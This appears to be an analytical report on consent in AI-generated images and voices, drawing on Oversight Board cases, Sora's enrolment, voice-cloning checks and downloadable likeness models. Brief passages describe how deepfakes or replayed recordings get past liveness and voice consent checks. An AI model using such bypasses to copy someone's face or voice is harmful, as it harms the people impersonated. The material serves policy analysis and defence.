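A private version of DignifAI is a harder test for de Ruiter's and Kirkpatrick's accounts. Suppose a man edits a stranger's photo to put her in a sweater, shows nobody and deletes it. Both accounts imply that he may have wronged her, but few people would think this as serious as making a secret sexual deepfake. Content therefore affects how bad a violation is, even though it can't establish whether there was one.

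### What an evaluator should record

Evaluators testing an image feature should record the subject's consent separately from the image's content, including what the subject agreed to and whether they knew about the image. They could then test the same request with and without consent. This is a *matched-context test*, which keeps the request fixed and changes only the user, the subject or the subject's consent. Evaluators also need the original photo, because DignifAI's harm lies in how it changes that photo.

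The surveys give reasons to record what happens to the image as well. Respondents rated making, sharing and viewing differently, so a single "deepfake" label would hide differences they considered important. The intended audience is worth recording too, since a picture may harm a woman more if it is sent to her family than if strangers see it.

The relationship between user and subject is relevant, but a system shouldn't treat closeness as a sign of consent. Survey respondents in *Violation of my body* were more lenient towards partners, but the perpetrators in Le and Döring's Reddit discussions often targeted people in their close social networks. A stated purpose is also weak evidence. A user's claim to be joking should not reassure anyone, as the title of a PsyPost article on a later study by Umbach and others shows: *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*.

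Surveys of attitudes can't measure how often abuse happens, and surveys of experience can miss cases. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) found that almost a quarter of respondents reported some form of image-based sexual abuse, and that altered or manipulated images were the least common form. But the researchers warn that people may not know someone has made or shared images of them. Attitudes may also have changed since 2023, when most respondents in the ten-country survey had little or no knowledge of deepfake pornography.

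Public opinion is no substitute for a particular person's consent. If 90% of people thought lengthening a skirt in a picture was harmless, a woman in the other 10% would still have reason to object to that edit in a picture of herself. These surveys also didn't measure what people lose when a system refuses an edit they want. A developer who used the ratings to set a filter would have evidence about harmful completions but none about false refusals, including refusals of trans people's edits to their own photos.

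## Meta's Oversight Board on nudity and consent

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created and funds the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Meta must obey the Board's ruling on a post, but it can reject the Board's policy recommendations. In January 2023 the Board overturned the removal of two photos a transgender and non-binary couple had posted of themselves. In July 2024 it ruled on AI-generated nudes of two famous women, one of which Meta had left on Instagram. Meta didn't make any of these pictures, but its mistakes resemble those of an AI developer. Removing a picture its subjects wanted to share is like a false refusal, and leaving up a picture its subject never agreed to lets the harm spread.

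### A fundraiser for chest surgery

The Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023) describes two posts from the Instagram account of a couple in the United States. In the 2021 photo, both were bare-chested, with flesh-coloured tape over their nipples. In the 2022 photo, one was clothed and the other was bare-chested, covering their nipples with their hands. The captions explained that the second person would soon have top surgery to create a flatter chest, and that the couple were raising money because they had struggled to get insurance cover.

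An automated system first rated the 2021 post as unlikely to break any rule. Three users then reported it for pornography and self-harm, and human reviewers left it up. After a fourth report, another reviewer removed it. Automated systems flagged the 2022 post three times. Human reviewers cleared it twice and removed it the third time. The couple appealed to Meta without success. Meta called the removals "enforcement errors" and restored the posts only after the Board took the cases.

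Repeated reviews made a wrongful removal more likely. If each reviewer had an independent 5% chance of wrongly removing an acceptable post, four reviews would raise the chance of removal to about 19%. The true rate is unknown, and reviewers who follow the same confusing guidance don't make independent mistakes. But however many reviews a post passed, one wrong decision after a later report was enough to take it down. The Board warned that people can exploit this by repeatedly reporting marginalised users.

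The reviewers had applied Meta's rule against sexual solicitation. Implicit solicitation requires both an offer or request for sex and a sexually suggestive element, but Meta's internal guidance interpreted both conditions loosely. It counted links to some outside sites as an offer, and it listed bare "female breasts" covered by hands or objects as a suggestive pose. A fundraising link and a taped chest could therefore count as solicitation, although nobody had offered sex. Meta's nudity rule allowed topless photos if the nipples were covered, but under the solicitation rule the tape covering them counted toward a violation.

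The Board found that the photos were not sexually suggestive. It also pointed out that the couple in them did not identify as women, so the guidance on female breasts did not apply. That second reason would not help a woman who covered her breasts with her hands in a post raising money for a mastectomy.

### Judging the subject's sex

Meta's nudity rule banned uncovered "female nipples", with exceptions for contexts such as breastfeeding, protest and gender confirmation surgery. Reviewers had to decide quickly whether a chest was female, then whether the person was trans or non-binary, and sometimes which operation the person had had and how much scarring was visible. Meta told reviewers to "default to female" and apply the stricter rule if the context was unclear and the person looked female. The guidance banned images of a trans woman's nipples after breast augmentation unless scarring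 was visible.

The Oversight Board objected that reviewers cannot reliably judge sex and gender from appearance, and that users cannot predict the result. It noted that the same picture would break the rule if a cisgender woman posted it, but not if a person who identified as non-binary did. The outcome depends on who is in the picture, as it should with a feminised selfie, but here it depends on the person's gender identity and not on their consent, which both people may have given.

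Meta defended the rule partly as a protection against NCII, which means using the subject's sex as a rough proxy for missing consent. The Board cited surveys in which women were 90% of the victims of non-consensual sharing. But this figure doesn't show what share of topless pictures of women are non-consensual, which a platform would need to know before inferring anything about consent from a woman's chest. Meta also appears to have removed many acceptable pictures. Between April and June 2022, it restored 21% of the Instagram posts that had been removed for nudity and appealed. The error rate for all removals may be different, since people presumably appeal when they think they have a good case.

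The Board's members disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted a nudity rule that ignored sex and gender. Others accepted that aim but doubted that Meta could deal with non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) without distinguishing by sex or gender. A third group thought human rights law allowed reasonable distinctions and that a neutral rule might cause other harm. They agreed to recommend that Meta first conduct a human rights impact assessment, then adopt "clear, objective, rights-respecting criteria" that do not discriminate by sex or gender identity.

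Public comments on the case were divided too. Mayworm, Albert and Haimson (2024), in *Misgendered During Moderation*, analysed 83 comments that the Board had published. Some commenters wanted Meta to explain its nudity rule better, some wanted it to drop the gendered wording, and some wanted it to treat all chests alike. Several said that removing a non-binary person's photo as female nudity misgenders them. The comments don't measure opinion among Meta's users generally, because the commenters chose to write in and the Board left out abusive comments.

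One commenter argued that Meta should either ban all bare chests or allow them all. Reviewers could then stop judging the sex of the person pictured, but they still wouldn't know whether that person had consented. Allowing all bare chests would leave up a topless photo that a former partner had posted without permission, and banning them would remove photos that people had posted of themselves.

### Two AI-generated nudes

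The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) concerns two pictures, one resembling an Indian public figure and the other an American one. The first showed a nude woman from behind with her face visible. An Instagram account that described itself as sharing only AI-generated images of Indian women posted it in a set with a beachwear picture that was probably its source. A user reported it for pornography. No one reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it automatically. The system later closed the user's appeal too. Meta removed the picture only after the Board took the case.

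The second picture showed someone groping a nude woman's breast. A user had posted it in a Facebook group for AI creations, with a caption naming the woman it resembled. Meta removed it automatically, because its specialists had already dealt with an identical post and added the image to a bank that software uses to find and delete copies.

Meta told the Board that it had banked the American picture because of news reports about its spread. It had found no such reports about the Indian picture, and banked that one only after the Board asked why it hadn't. The women's treatment therefore depended on press coverage, which most victims never get.

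Meta's nudity rule covered the picture of the American woman because a hand was squeezing her breast, but not the one of the Indian woman, because it was not a close-up of her buttocks. Both pictures broke a rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop" in Meta's bullying policy.

### A rule about consent instead of editing

The Board agreed that both pictures should be removed, but it thought the photoshop rule was badly worded and in the wrong policy. "Photoshop" suggests manual editing, while much of this material now comes from AI models. Putting the rule under bullying suggests that whoever posts the picture means to hurt someone, but the user who posted the American picture said they wanted to entertain people, and others want followers or money. The RATI Foundation, an Indian organisation that helps victims get such images removed, had never heard of the rule. The Board recommended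 replacing "derogatory" with "non-consensual" and moving the ban to Meta's policy on adult sexual exploitation, which already covered NCII.

This change would also match the rule more closely to the harm. The Oversight Board rejected labels because the damage comes from people sharing and seeing the image, not only from their believing it. Anyone who followed an account devoted to AI images already knew the images were fake. A rule about consent can also, in principle, allow an adult to sexualise a picture of herself, which a rule against sexualised editing prohibits.

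Meta's exploitation policy required some sign that consent was missing, such as a vengeful caption, a news report of a leak or a complaint from the person pictured. The photoshop rule required no such sign, because Meta presumed that anyone would object to the edit. If Meta had moved the photoshop ban into the exploitation policy and kept the existing signs, AI-generated nudes could have become harder to remove. The Board therefore proposed a new sign, namely any context indicating that the nude or sexual parts of an image were AI-generated or manipulated.

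### Does AI generation show that consent is missing?

The inference is reasonable for many pictures. A posed intimate photo is weak evidence that the woman in it agreed at least to be photographed, but a synthetic nude provides no such evidence, because anyone can make one without involving her. The inference matters most for subjects a platform cannot reach. A woman who has no account may never see the picture, and if she isn't famous, journalists are unlikely to report it. Without a presumption in her favour, the picture stays up because nobody has complained.

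The same inference is wrong about people who make synthetic images of themselves. A trans woman might use AI to picture her chest after surgery and post the result from her own account. Some adult creators reportedly asked Grok for sexualised versions of their own photos. If subjects had consented to one in ten of the AI-made sexual images of real people on a platform, a rule that presumed non-consent would be right nine times out of ten but wrong about everyone who had consented.

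The Oversight Board admitted that its proposal might occasionally remove a consensual image, but did not estimate how often. It cited the couple's case as a reason to worry about removing too much. Its main reply was that Meta already presumed such images were unwanted under the photoshop rule. This shows that the proposal would add few new mistakes, but it does not show that the existing presumption is accurate.

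The Board also considered presuming non-consent for all intimate images, including ordinary photos. It rejected this because Meta would remove too many acceptable posts and Meta's automated tools could not apply the rule. Treating AI images differently is easier to defend while few people make sexual AI images of themselves. If more people do, the presumption that such images are non-consensual will be wrong more often.

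A platform could reduce those mistakes by also considering who posted the image, much as X could have compared the accounts in Grok's threads. An account that has long shown the same woman's face and describes her transition gives some reason to think she posted the picture herself. An account that shares AI nudes of many different women cannot plausibly belong to all of them. The platform would still be inferring from context, and a former partner could build a convincing account in a woman's name. But looking at the account would distinguish the trans woman's account from the one in the Indian case better than checking only whether the image was AI-generated.

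### A woman who was not famous

The Board returned to the subject in June 2026 with *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*. In September 2025, an Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Two users reported it, but nobody at Meta reviewed their reports. One of the users told the Board that the video was AI-generated and impersonated a friend, who had not consented and had already closed her account.

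After the Board raised the case, Meta's specialists decided that the video broke no rule and limited it to adults. They said they had no indication that it showed "a real person", because no such person had complained. Meta said it would have removed the video if the woman had reported it herself. To get it removed, she therefore had to find it on a platform she had left and report it there. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* argued that Meta had judged the video as nudity when the harm was the lack of consent.

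The Oversight Board ordered the video's removal and called AI-generated impersonation "non-consensual by default". It still preferred its 2024 proposal, but Meta had not adopted it, so the Board asked for a narrower sign of missing consent, which is context showing that content is an AI-generated sexualised impersonation of a real person. This sign seems not to cover a woman who posts a synthetic picture of herself, since she isn't impersonating anyone. But the Board describes impersonation as using a person's likeness without their consent, so a reviewer would have to decide whether consent was missing before applying the sign.

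In practice the evidence would have to come from captions, comments and reports. The Board suggested that if these gave no sign of impersonation and the user had disclosed using AI, Meta might conclude that the person was fictional. Someone could exploit this to keep a video of a real woman online by labelling it as AI and leaving out her name.

The Board's other proposal would provide better evidence by letting users name trusted friends or relatives who could report intimate images on their behalf. Meta had said that it could not verify reports from third parties, and that false ones might lead it to remove pictures of consenting adults. Having users choose the reporters in advance partly addresses these concerns, but it would not have helped a woman who had closed her account without naming anyone. Some members wanted Meta to consider letting any account holder who recognised someone in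 that position report the content. The Board also considered software that would search for a user's face, but rejected it because of concerns about privacy, surveillance and bias.

### How Meta responded

Meta said it would implement all three of the 2023 recommendations "in part". In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing A Photo*, the company promised a focused internal review of its nudity policy instead of the full impact assessment. It argued that allowing all nudity for all genders would risk spreading non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and that women and gender non-conforming people might suffer most. It also agreed to align its internal guidance on solicitation with the public rule, but was reluctant to publish examples that might help people evade the rule.

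Meta accepted less of the 2024 advice. According to the Oversight Board, Meta added AI-generated images to its definition of NCII in October 2025 but did not agree to treat AI generation as a sign that consent was missing. Meta also did not expect to replace "derogatory" with "non-consensual", and was still working on a substitute for "photoshop". The old phrase was still in Meta's *Bullying and harassment* policy in August 2026.

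In its reply to the 2026 decision, also titled *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, Meta says it will keep its existing signs of missing consent and is "assessing feasibility" of reports by trusted contacts. Meta gave the same answer about bullying reports in *Gender Identity Debate Videos*, its reply to an earlier Board case on videos about trans people. Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'* reported that Meta also declined to commit to identifying how its policy changes might harm LGBTQIA+ people. Mayworm and colleagues note that critics question the Board's value because Meta can ignore its recommendations.

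Three of Meta's rules now cover sexual images of adults, and they treat consent differently.

| Rule | What Meta needs to know about consent | Treatment of AI images |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | Nothing | Removes AI nudity as it would a photo |
| Adult sexual exploitation | A listed sign that consent is missing | Covers them, but AI generation is not a listed sign |
| Derogatory sexualised photoshop | Nothing, because Meta presumes the edit is unwanted | Covers sexualised edits of real people |

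Meta's current *Adult nudity and sexual activity* policy still bans visible "female nipples" outside certain contexts. Images related to gender confirmation surgery carry a warning label and are limited to adults. Images of nipples in a medical context, including after a mastectomy, carry a label but no age limit. Photos of similar chests could therefore reach different audiences depending on why the person had surgery. The policy also limits images to adults when nudity is covered only by an opaque object, so the photos of the couple's taped chests might get an age limit today if a reviewer classed the chests as female.

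The surgery exception extends to digital images, which should help a trans woman who posts an AI preview of her chest. But if the preview puts her face on a nude synthetic body, Meta might still remove it under the photoshop rule, which applies whether or not she wanted the picture.

Meta's *Adult Sexual Exploitation* policy bans the promotion of "nudify" apps, but its NCII rule has a gap for synthetic images because it covers only images that are non-commercial *and* produced in a private setting. In 2024, the Board quoted this condition as non-commercial *or* private. The rule may therefore miss deepfakes of a woman that a user sells, or that show her undressed on a public beach. The Board had recommended dropping the non-commercial and private condition for AI images. Other rules might still prohibit such an image, but it could stay up if it showed too little skin to violate them, as Meta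 thought the 2026 video did.

### Wanted pictures removed, unwanted ones left up

In the 2023 case, human reviewers looked at the couple's posts repeatedly until someone made a mistake, while in the Indian case no reviewer looked at the picture before the Board intervened. More reviews would probably have helped the Indian woman, but they hurt the couple because reviewers were enforcing a rule that applied whether or not the people pictured had consented.

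In both cases, the text accompanying the pictures provided useful evidence. The couple's captions explained who they were and why they were showing their chests, and the other account said that it shared only AI images of Indian women. A reviewer who read this text and asked about consent would probably have decided both cases correctly. The case of the 2026 video was harder to decide, because the main evidence was a friend's statement that Meta could not check.

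The Board also had to infer whether the women had consented. Its 2024 decision includes statements from the user who reported the Indian picture and the user who posted the American one, but none from either woman. The Board concluded from the context that they had not consented, which is very likely true.

The two mistakes harmed different people. The couple lost posts that were raising money for an operation, but they knew about the removals, could appeal and eventually got the posts back. The women in the synthetic images had no comparable way to undo the harm, since removing a picture from Instagram does not delete copies that others have saved. That difference is a reason to hide a suspected deepfake while Meta investigates, but a weaker reason to remove one permanently when the person who posted it can show that she is its subject.

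## Checking consent before copying a face or a voice

Meta had to guess from captions, accounts and reports whether the people in Instagram pictures had agreed to them. OpenAI tried to get consent beforehand in its video app Sora, released on 30 September 2025, which was meant to put living people into generated scenes only after they had recorded themselves in the app. Some voice-cloning companies use a similar step. These checks give stronger evidence of consent than ticking a box, but they leave much unsettled about later uses and can reject people who do consent.

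### Enrolling a face in Sora

To enrol, a user made what OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* calls a "short one-time video-and-audio recording" to verify their identity and capture their likeness. According to NDTV, the user read a short string of numbers aloud, turned their head in various directions and recorded a brief clip of their voice. OpenAI first called the resulting likeness a "cameo" and later a "character".

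These instructions work as a *liveness check*. A printed photo can't show a head turning, and an old video of someone is unlikely to include the right numbers if the app changes them each time. Sora also built the likeness from the same recording, so the app copied the face that had passed the check. Google's try-on tool can't ensure this because it relies on self-attestation.

A genuine recording therefore shows that the person in front of the camera has this face and took part in enrolling it. It doesn't show that they took part freely, since a controlling partner could be coercing them from behind the phone. It also doesn't establish their name, but Sora didn't need a name to copy a face. The steps NDTV listed don't include showing an identity document, which helps a trans woman whose passport still has her old name and photo.

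Deepfakes could also fool the check. Reality Defender reported in October 2025 that it had got past Sora's identity safeguards within 24 hours with deepfakes of well-known people. The company sells deepfake detection and profits from such findings, but the method is plausible because software that can animate a face from public footage can also show the person turning their head and reading numbers.

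### What enrolling left open

After enrolling, the subject chose who could use the likeness. At launch, the choices were only the subject, the subject and friends, or any Sora user (The Washington Post, 2025). When OpenAI extended the feature to pets and invented characters, the menu had four options, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's character cameos will let you put pets and original personas*: "only me", "people I approve", "mutuals" and "everyone".

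These settings controlled who could make a video, but not what happened in it. The journalist Katie Notopoulos opened her likeness to everyone and found that a stranger had made a video of her pregnant. His profile was full of videos of women with large pregnant bellies, which she recognised as fetish content. Willison (2025), in *Sora might have a 'pervert' problem on its hands*, doubted that any classifier could cover the enormous variety of fetishes. The campaign group Public Citizen complained of the same problem and listed other non-nude fetish genres, including inflation and giantess videos.

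Notopoulos had consented, through a genuine check, to strangers using her face. But she had not consented to this specific use and could not have anticipated it. The same video might have delighted a woman who wanted to announce her pregnancy with a joke.

OpenAI's filters were not designed to settle cases that depend on the subject's consent. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports that in tests they blocked 98.4% of unsafe outputs that combined nudity or sexual content with a real person's likeness, and let through 97.6% of the harmless ones. But OpenAI used its own content policy to decide which outputs were unsafe. Under that policy, a fully clothed pregnancy video might count as harmless even if its subject had not consented, and blocking a woman's sexual video of herself would count as a success even though she consented. The figures therefore measure how well the filters enforced the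 policy, not the rates of harmful completion or false refusal when these depend on the subject's consent.

OpenAI soon gave subjects some control over content. Creative Bloq quotes an announcement of 5 October 2025 that people could write instructions restricting how others used their likeness. By March 2026, OpenAI also offered a stricter setting, described in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), which limited major changes to the subject's appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations. A trans man could have used this setting to make it harder for others to feminise him. A written instruction is more useful than a general filter because it records what a particular person objects to, but the person still has to foresee the objection and the software has to recognise the situation.

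### Notice and withdrawal

Sora also notified people when someone used their likeness, and they could approve the use or delete the video, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). OpenAI promised in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) that subjects could always see videos containing their likeness, including other users' unpublished drafts. It said they could delete or report any of these videos and revoke access to their likeness at any time.

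A person whose likeness was used in Sora could see a draft and might delete it before its maker published it. This was a large improvement on Meta's 2026 case, in which the woman had no such notice. Notopoulos could find the stranger's video and work out its purpose, which no reviewer would have known to ask her about.

But a draft exists before anyone can review it. If making an image without consent is wrong even when nobody shares it, as Kirkpatrick argues, deleting it later doesn't prevent the wrong. Deletion may also come too late to stop a video from circulating, because users could download videos, and neither deleting a video nor revoking access removed those copies. OpenAI added visible watermarks and hidden data about a video's origin, which help trace copies but don't remove them.

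Asking the subject for approval before every video would have closed most of this gap. But subjects with many friends on the app would have found it tiresome, and people who get constant requests tend to approve them without looking. A reasonable compromise would be to let trusted friends make ordinary scenes without asking, and to ask the subject about any video that changed their body, undressed them or came from a stranger.

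### People who never enrolled

Sora's rule was that real people should not appear unless they had enrolled. To enforce it, the app had to recognise people who had never given it a recording. Users nevertheless made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reported that Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, several talent agencies and OpenAI issued a joint statement on 20 October 2025 about stronger protection for voices and likenesses.

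Cranston is famous enough for a union and his agents to take up his complaint, an advantage most people in his position lack. But at launch, a stranger had few ways to put a private person in a video, because the model was unlikely to be able to reproduce her face from its training data and OpenAI restricted uploads of photos that showed realistic people.

Other public figures wanted the attention. Scientific American discusses the boxer and influencer Jake Paul, who let people make videos with his likeness. A ban on depicting any public figure would have blocked those videos even though Paul had consented.

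Users made videos of dead people, who could neither enrol nor refuse, including Robin Williams, George Carlin and Martin Luther King Jr., and families objected. King's daughter Bernice, a lawyer, called many of the depictions of her father "foolishness", Fortune (2025) reported. She said that many US states let estates control a dead person's likeness, in some cases for up to 100 years. OpenAI paused videos of King in October 2025. The company acted on videos of the dead only after an outcry from estates and the union, according to NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026).

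An estate's permission is sometimes a poor substitute for the subject's consent. Heirs may know what the person would have wanted, or they may mainly want a fee. They may also object to a documentary or satire that the public has good reason to see. But requiring no permission at all would mean treating the person's death as consent.

### From enrolment back to self-attestation

On 23 March 2026 OpenAI loosened its rule to let users make videos from photos of family and friends after attesting that the people shown had consented. Users could then include a grandmother who would never install the app, but they could also use a photo of a former partner who hadn't enrolled. OpenAI's description of the option doesn't mention notifying the people in the photo.

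OpenAI partly compensated by applying stricter content limits to videos made from uploaded photos than to those made from enrolled likenesses, and stricter limits still when a photo showed a child or someone who looked young. It makes sense to permit less when the evidence of consent is weaker. A user's word that a friend has consented may be enough for a video of her waving at a birthday party, but it shouldn't be for one that changes her body.

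Nobody learned much about how the new rule worked, because OpenAI announced the next day that it would close Sora, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported. OpenAI shut the app and website on 26 April and set 24 September as the end of developers' access. The Decoder attributed the decision to OpenAI shifting computing power towards coding tools and business customers, so the closure isn't evidence that consent verification failed. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported a plan to bring the model back. The plan involved a start-up making tools for film production, but the two sides had not settled terms.

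### Cloning a voice to keep it or to steal it

Voice cloning can help people who lose their speech to illness. Motor neurone disease (MND), whose most common form is amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), weakens the muscles used for speech. Many people with MND eventually communicate by typing or by selecting letters with their eyes, and a computer reads the text aloud. With a cloned voice, the computer can sound like them rather than use a stock voice.

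Old recordings can be enough to clone a voice. Jennifer Wexton, then a US congresswoman, had progressive supranuclear palsy, a disease that damages speech. In July 2024 she addressed the House of Representatives in a voice that the company ElevenLabs had cloned from her earlier speeches. Those speeches are public, so an impostor could have cloned her voice from them too.

The US Federal Trade Commission warned in March 2023 about phone calls in which a scammer imitates a relative in trouble and asks for money. The scammer can copy the voice from a short clip on social media. This harms the person who answers the phone and loses the money, as well as the subject whose voice is copied. Filtering the script wouldn't reliably stop the scam, because someone with motor neurone disease may urgently need to say "I've had an accident and I need help."

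### Six voice-cloning products

In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published an assessment of six voice-cloning services. Its researchers tried to clone a speaker's voice from publicly available audio and easily succeeded with four of the services.

| Product | Evidence of the speaker's consent | Needed to open an account |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | The user's own statement | More than a name or email address |
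| Speechify | The user's own statement | Only a name or email address, or both |
| PlayHT | The user's own statement | Only a name or email address, or both |
| Lovo | The user's own statement | Only a name or email address, or both |
| Descript | A recording of the speaker reading a consent statement | Only a name or email address, or both |
| Resemble AI | Audio recorded in real time | More than a name or email address |

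ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked users to confirm that they had the right to clone the voice, but had no technical way to check. Consumer Reports concluded that Descript and Resemble AI had made misuse harder. The table's two columns cover different protections. A consent recording can prevent the clone from being made, while payment details may help investigators find a fraudster afterwards. Descript had the stronger check on the speaker but one of the weaker checks on the customer.

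The assessment covered particular products at one time, and some have new owners or offer several kinds of clone. Meta bought PlayAI, the company behind PlayHT, in July 2025. ElevenLabs has used a stricter procedure for its higher-quality "professional" clones than for its instant ones. The user must read out text shown on the screen for a professional clone, while an instant clone needs only a short sample. Whether a company checks consent can therefore depend on which kind of clone the customer chooses.

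### Reading a statement aloud

A spoken consent check usually has two parts. Speech recognition tests whether the recording contains the required words, and speaker verification tests whether the voice matches the audio that the customer wants to clone. In Microsoft's version for business customers, the speaker is asked to state their own name and the name of the company that will use the voice. These details make the consent more specific than a general agreement to cloning, and make an old recording of the speaker much less useful to an impostor.

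The check has three weaknesses. First, someone can play a recording into a microphone, so "recorded in real time" doesn't guarantee a live speaker. Second, if the wording never changes, an impostor can prepare it in advance by having a voice clone from a service with weaker rules read it out. A random sentence with a short time limit makes this harder, although less so as cloning software gets faster. Third, the permission is open-ended, which is the same problem Notopoulos had with her face.

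In March 2024, OpenAI was limiting its voice-cloning model, Voice Engine, to a small group of partners. Its terms required partners to get explicit and informed consent from the original speaker, and barred them from letting individual users create their own voices. The company argued that any wide release should include a way to verify that speakers were knowingly adding their voices, and a list of prominent people whose voices nobody could clone. The ban on individual users prevented some fraud, but it also excluded people with motor neurone disease who had no partner organisation to apply through.

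### When the speaker can no longer speak

Someone who has lost their speech can't read a statement aloud, and a person with slurred speech may read every word correctly and still fail the check, because the software transcribes the words wrongly or fails to match the voice to recordings from before the illness.

A consent check that relies on speech recognition can wrongly reject people with impaired speech. Green, MacDonald and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Speech Recognition of Disordered Speech*, recorded short phrases from 432 people with impaired speech. Recognisers trained on typical speech had a median word error rate of about 31%, and models adapted to each speaker reduced it to 4.6%. The study didn't test consent checks, which can tolerate some errors, but a check that demanded an exact reading would reject many of these speakers. Adapting the software to a new customer also requires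 recordings that the customer may struggle to make.

Sora's enrolment would have been a similar barrier, because people had to speak and turn their heads, and MND can take away both abilities.

One solution is to record early, and speech therapists encourage people with MND to "bank" their voices soon after diagnosis. Apple's Personal Voice, introduced in 2023, originally asked users to read prompts for about 15 minutes, and a version announced in 2025 needed only ten phrases. Reading random prompts is good evidence that the speaker is present and taking part. But early recording doesn't help people who had already lost their speech, or who were occupied with other things in the months after diagnosis and didn't record in time.

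Programmes that restore lost voices rely on someone who knows the patient to check consent. In one of OpenAI's pilots, doctors at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute in Rhode Island restored the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech because of a brain tumour. They used 15 seconds of audio from a video she had recorded for a school project. ElevenLabs gives free licences to people who have lost their voices, and works with charities such as Bridging Voice, which supports people with ALS. A clinician or charity worker can meet the patient, confirm that the old recording is of them and ask what they want.

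This still verifies consent, but the evidence comes from a person instead of a voice match. The patient doesn't have to speak to agree, and can type, nod or use an eye tracker instead. A company without medical partners could do something similar on a video call. It could ask the patient unpredictable questions, to be answered with whatever device they normally use, and compare their face with a dated video that contains the old voice.

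An alternative check for patients who can't pass the automatic one costs more, and fraudsters might pretend to be ill to use it. Confirmation from a clinic would deter most of them. Offering no alternative is worse, because a patient whom the automatic check rejects can't fix the problem by trying again in a quieter room.

### Who else fails an identity check

Ordinary identity checks also reject some people who are telling the truth. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) tested five commercial systems that compare a selfie with the photo on an identity document, using 3,991 volunteers. One of the systems that treated demographic groups equally still wrongly rejected 10.5% of people (±4.5 percentage points). Another system rejected Black people and people with darker skin more often than others. At a rejection rate of 10.5%, a consent check would turn away about 105 of every 1,000 subjects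 who had agreed, on the first attempt.

The researchers compared people by age, gender, race and skin tone, so their results don't show how often the systems reject trans people. Difficulties are likely because hormones and surgery can change a face, and identity documents are often out of date. In the 2015 US Transgender Survey, only 11% of respondents said that all their identity documents had the name and gender they preferred. CNBC reported in 2018 that Uber had locked out transgender drivers after its software failed to match their selfies with earlier photos.

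The best-known error rates for trans people come from *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019), which tested commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photo. The services were right for 98.3% of photos labelled as women, 87.3% of those labelled as trans women and 70.5% of those labelled as trans men. They were never right about non-binary people, because they offered only two answers. Matching two faces is a different task, so 70.5% isn't an estimate of the share of trans men who would pass a consent check. But the figures show why a system shouldn't compare its guess of someone's gender with the sex marker on a document.

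A better check would use old evidence only when necessary. To edit a selfie taken today, a trans woman needs to show only that her face matches it, so she doesn't need her passport. Proving that a photo from before her transition shows her is harder, as it would have been with the teenage snapshots that Junia Joplin gave Lensa. A system could accept intermediate photos that connect the two appearances, or someone she knew at the time could vouch for her. Either option would require her to reveal more of her past than a cisgender user would have to.

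Matching a voice against older recordings could also fail even when the speaker is the same person. Testosterone usually lowers a trans man's voice, and trans women may train their voices to sound different.

### The cost of keeping faces and voices

A consent check collects the material that an impersonator would most want, and people can't change their faces after a leak the way they can change a password. In July 2025, hackers obtained about 72,000 images from Tea, an app on which women share warnings about men they have dated. About 13,000 of the images were selfies and photos of identity documents that users had submitted to verify their accounts.

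Trans people may have more to lose, since a file that links their old name and face to their current ones can reveal their history to an employer or a harasser. Research on the matching problem has already caused such harm. The Verge reported in 2017 that academics studying how hormone therapy affects face recognition had built a dataset from trans people's YouTube videos about their transitions, and that some of those people hadn't known.

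A provider can reduce the risk by doing the comparison on the user's device, or by deleting the recording once it has made a decision. Apple processes Personal Voice recordings on the device. Sora had to keep a working likeness because friends might use it months later, so repeated use creates a privacy risk that a single self-edit doesn't. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* says the company will permanently delete users' data once any final export window has passed. A service that needs only a single match has little justification for keeping the scan.

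### Models that anyone can download

All these checks depend on a company controlling the user's access to the model. Someone who downloads an image generator can run it without going through a company. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studies downloadable models that other people had already adapted to depict particular individuals.

The usual technique is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of trainable values to an existing model and leaves the rest unchanged. According to the guides and model descriptions that the researchers examined, 20 pictures, about 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory could be enough. The resulting file can generate any number of new pictures of one person. A trans woman could train such a model on her own photos to see herself in ways that commercial services refuse to show, but a former partner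 who had kept 20 of her photos could also train one without her consent.

On Civitai, a site for sharing image models, the researchers found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total. The tag was often applied to people who were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of the just over 2,000 models they reviewed more closely on Civitai and the larger platform Hugging Face, 96% depicted women. None of the model descriptions they examined mentioned the subjects' consent.

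Hawkins and colleagues didn't generate images with the models, for ethical reasons, so they can't say how many sexual pictures users made. Nearly 15% of the "Celebrity" models carried the tag "sexy", but far fewer had explicit tags such as "nude". Uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags, because Civitai banned sexual images of real people. However, its rules covered pictures on the site and did not clearly prohibit models that could produce such images once downloaded. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people shown, yet it hosted almost 200 of the models in the closer review.

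The sites that host these files could check for consent, even though the models can't. The researchers recommend that platforms require evidence of consent before hosting a model of a real person. Banning prolific uploaders would also help, since one account had published 975 of the models, but about half of the 2,804 uploaders had published only one. Enforcement can work. Civitai also banned models designed to make photorealistic pictures of children, and the study found none on the site.

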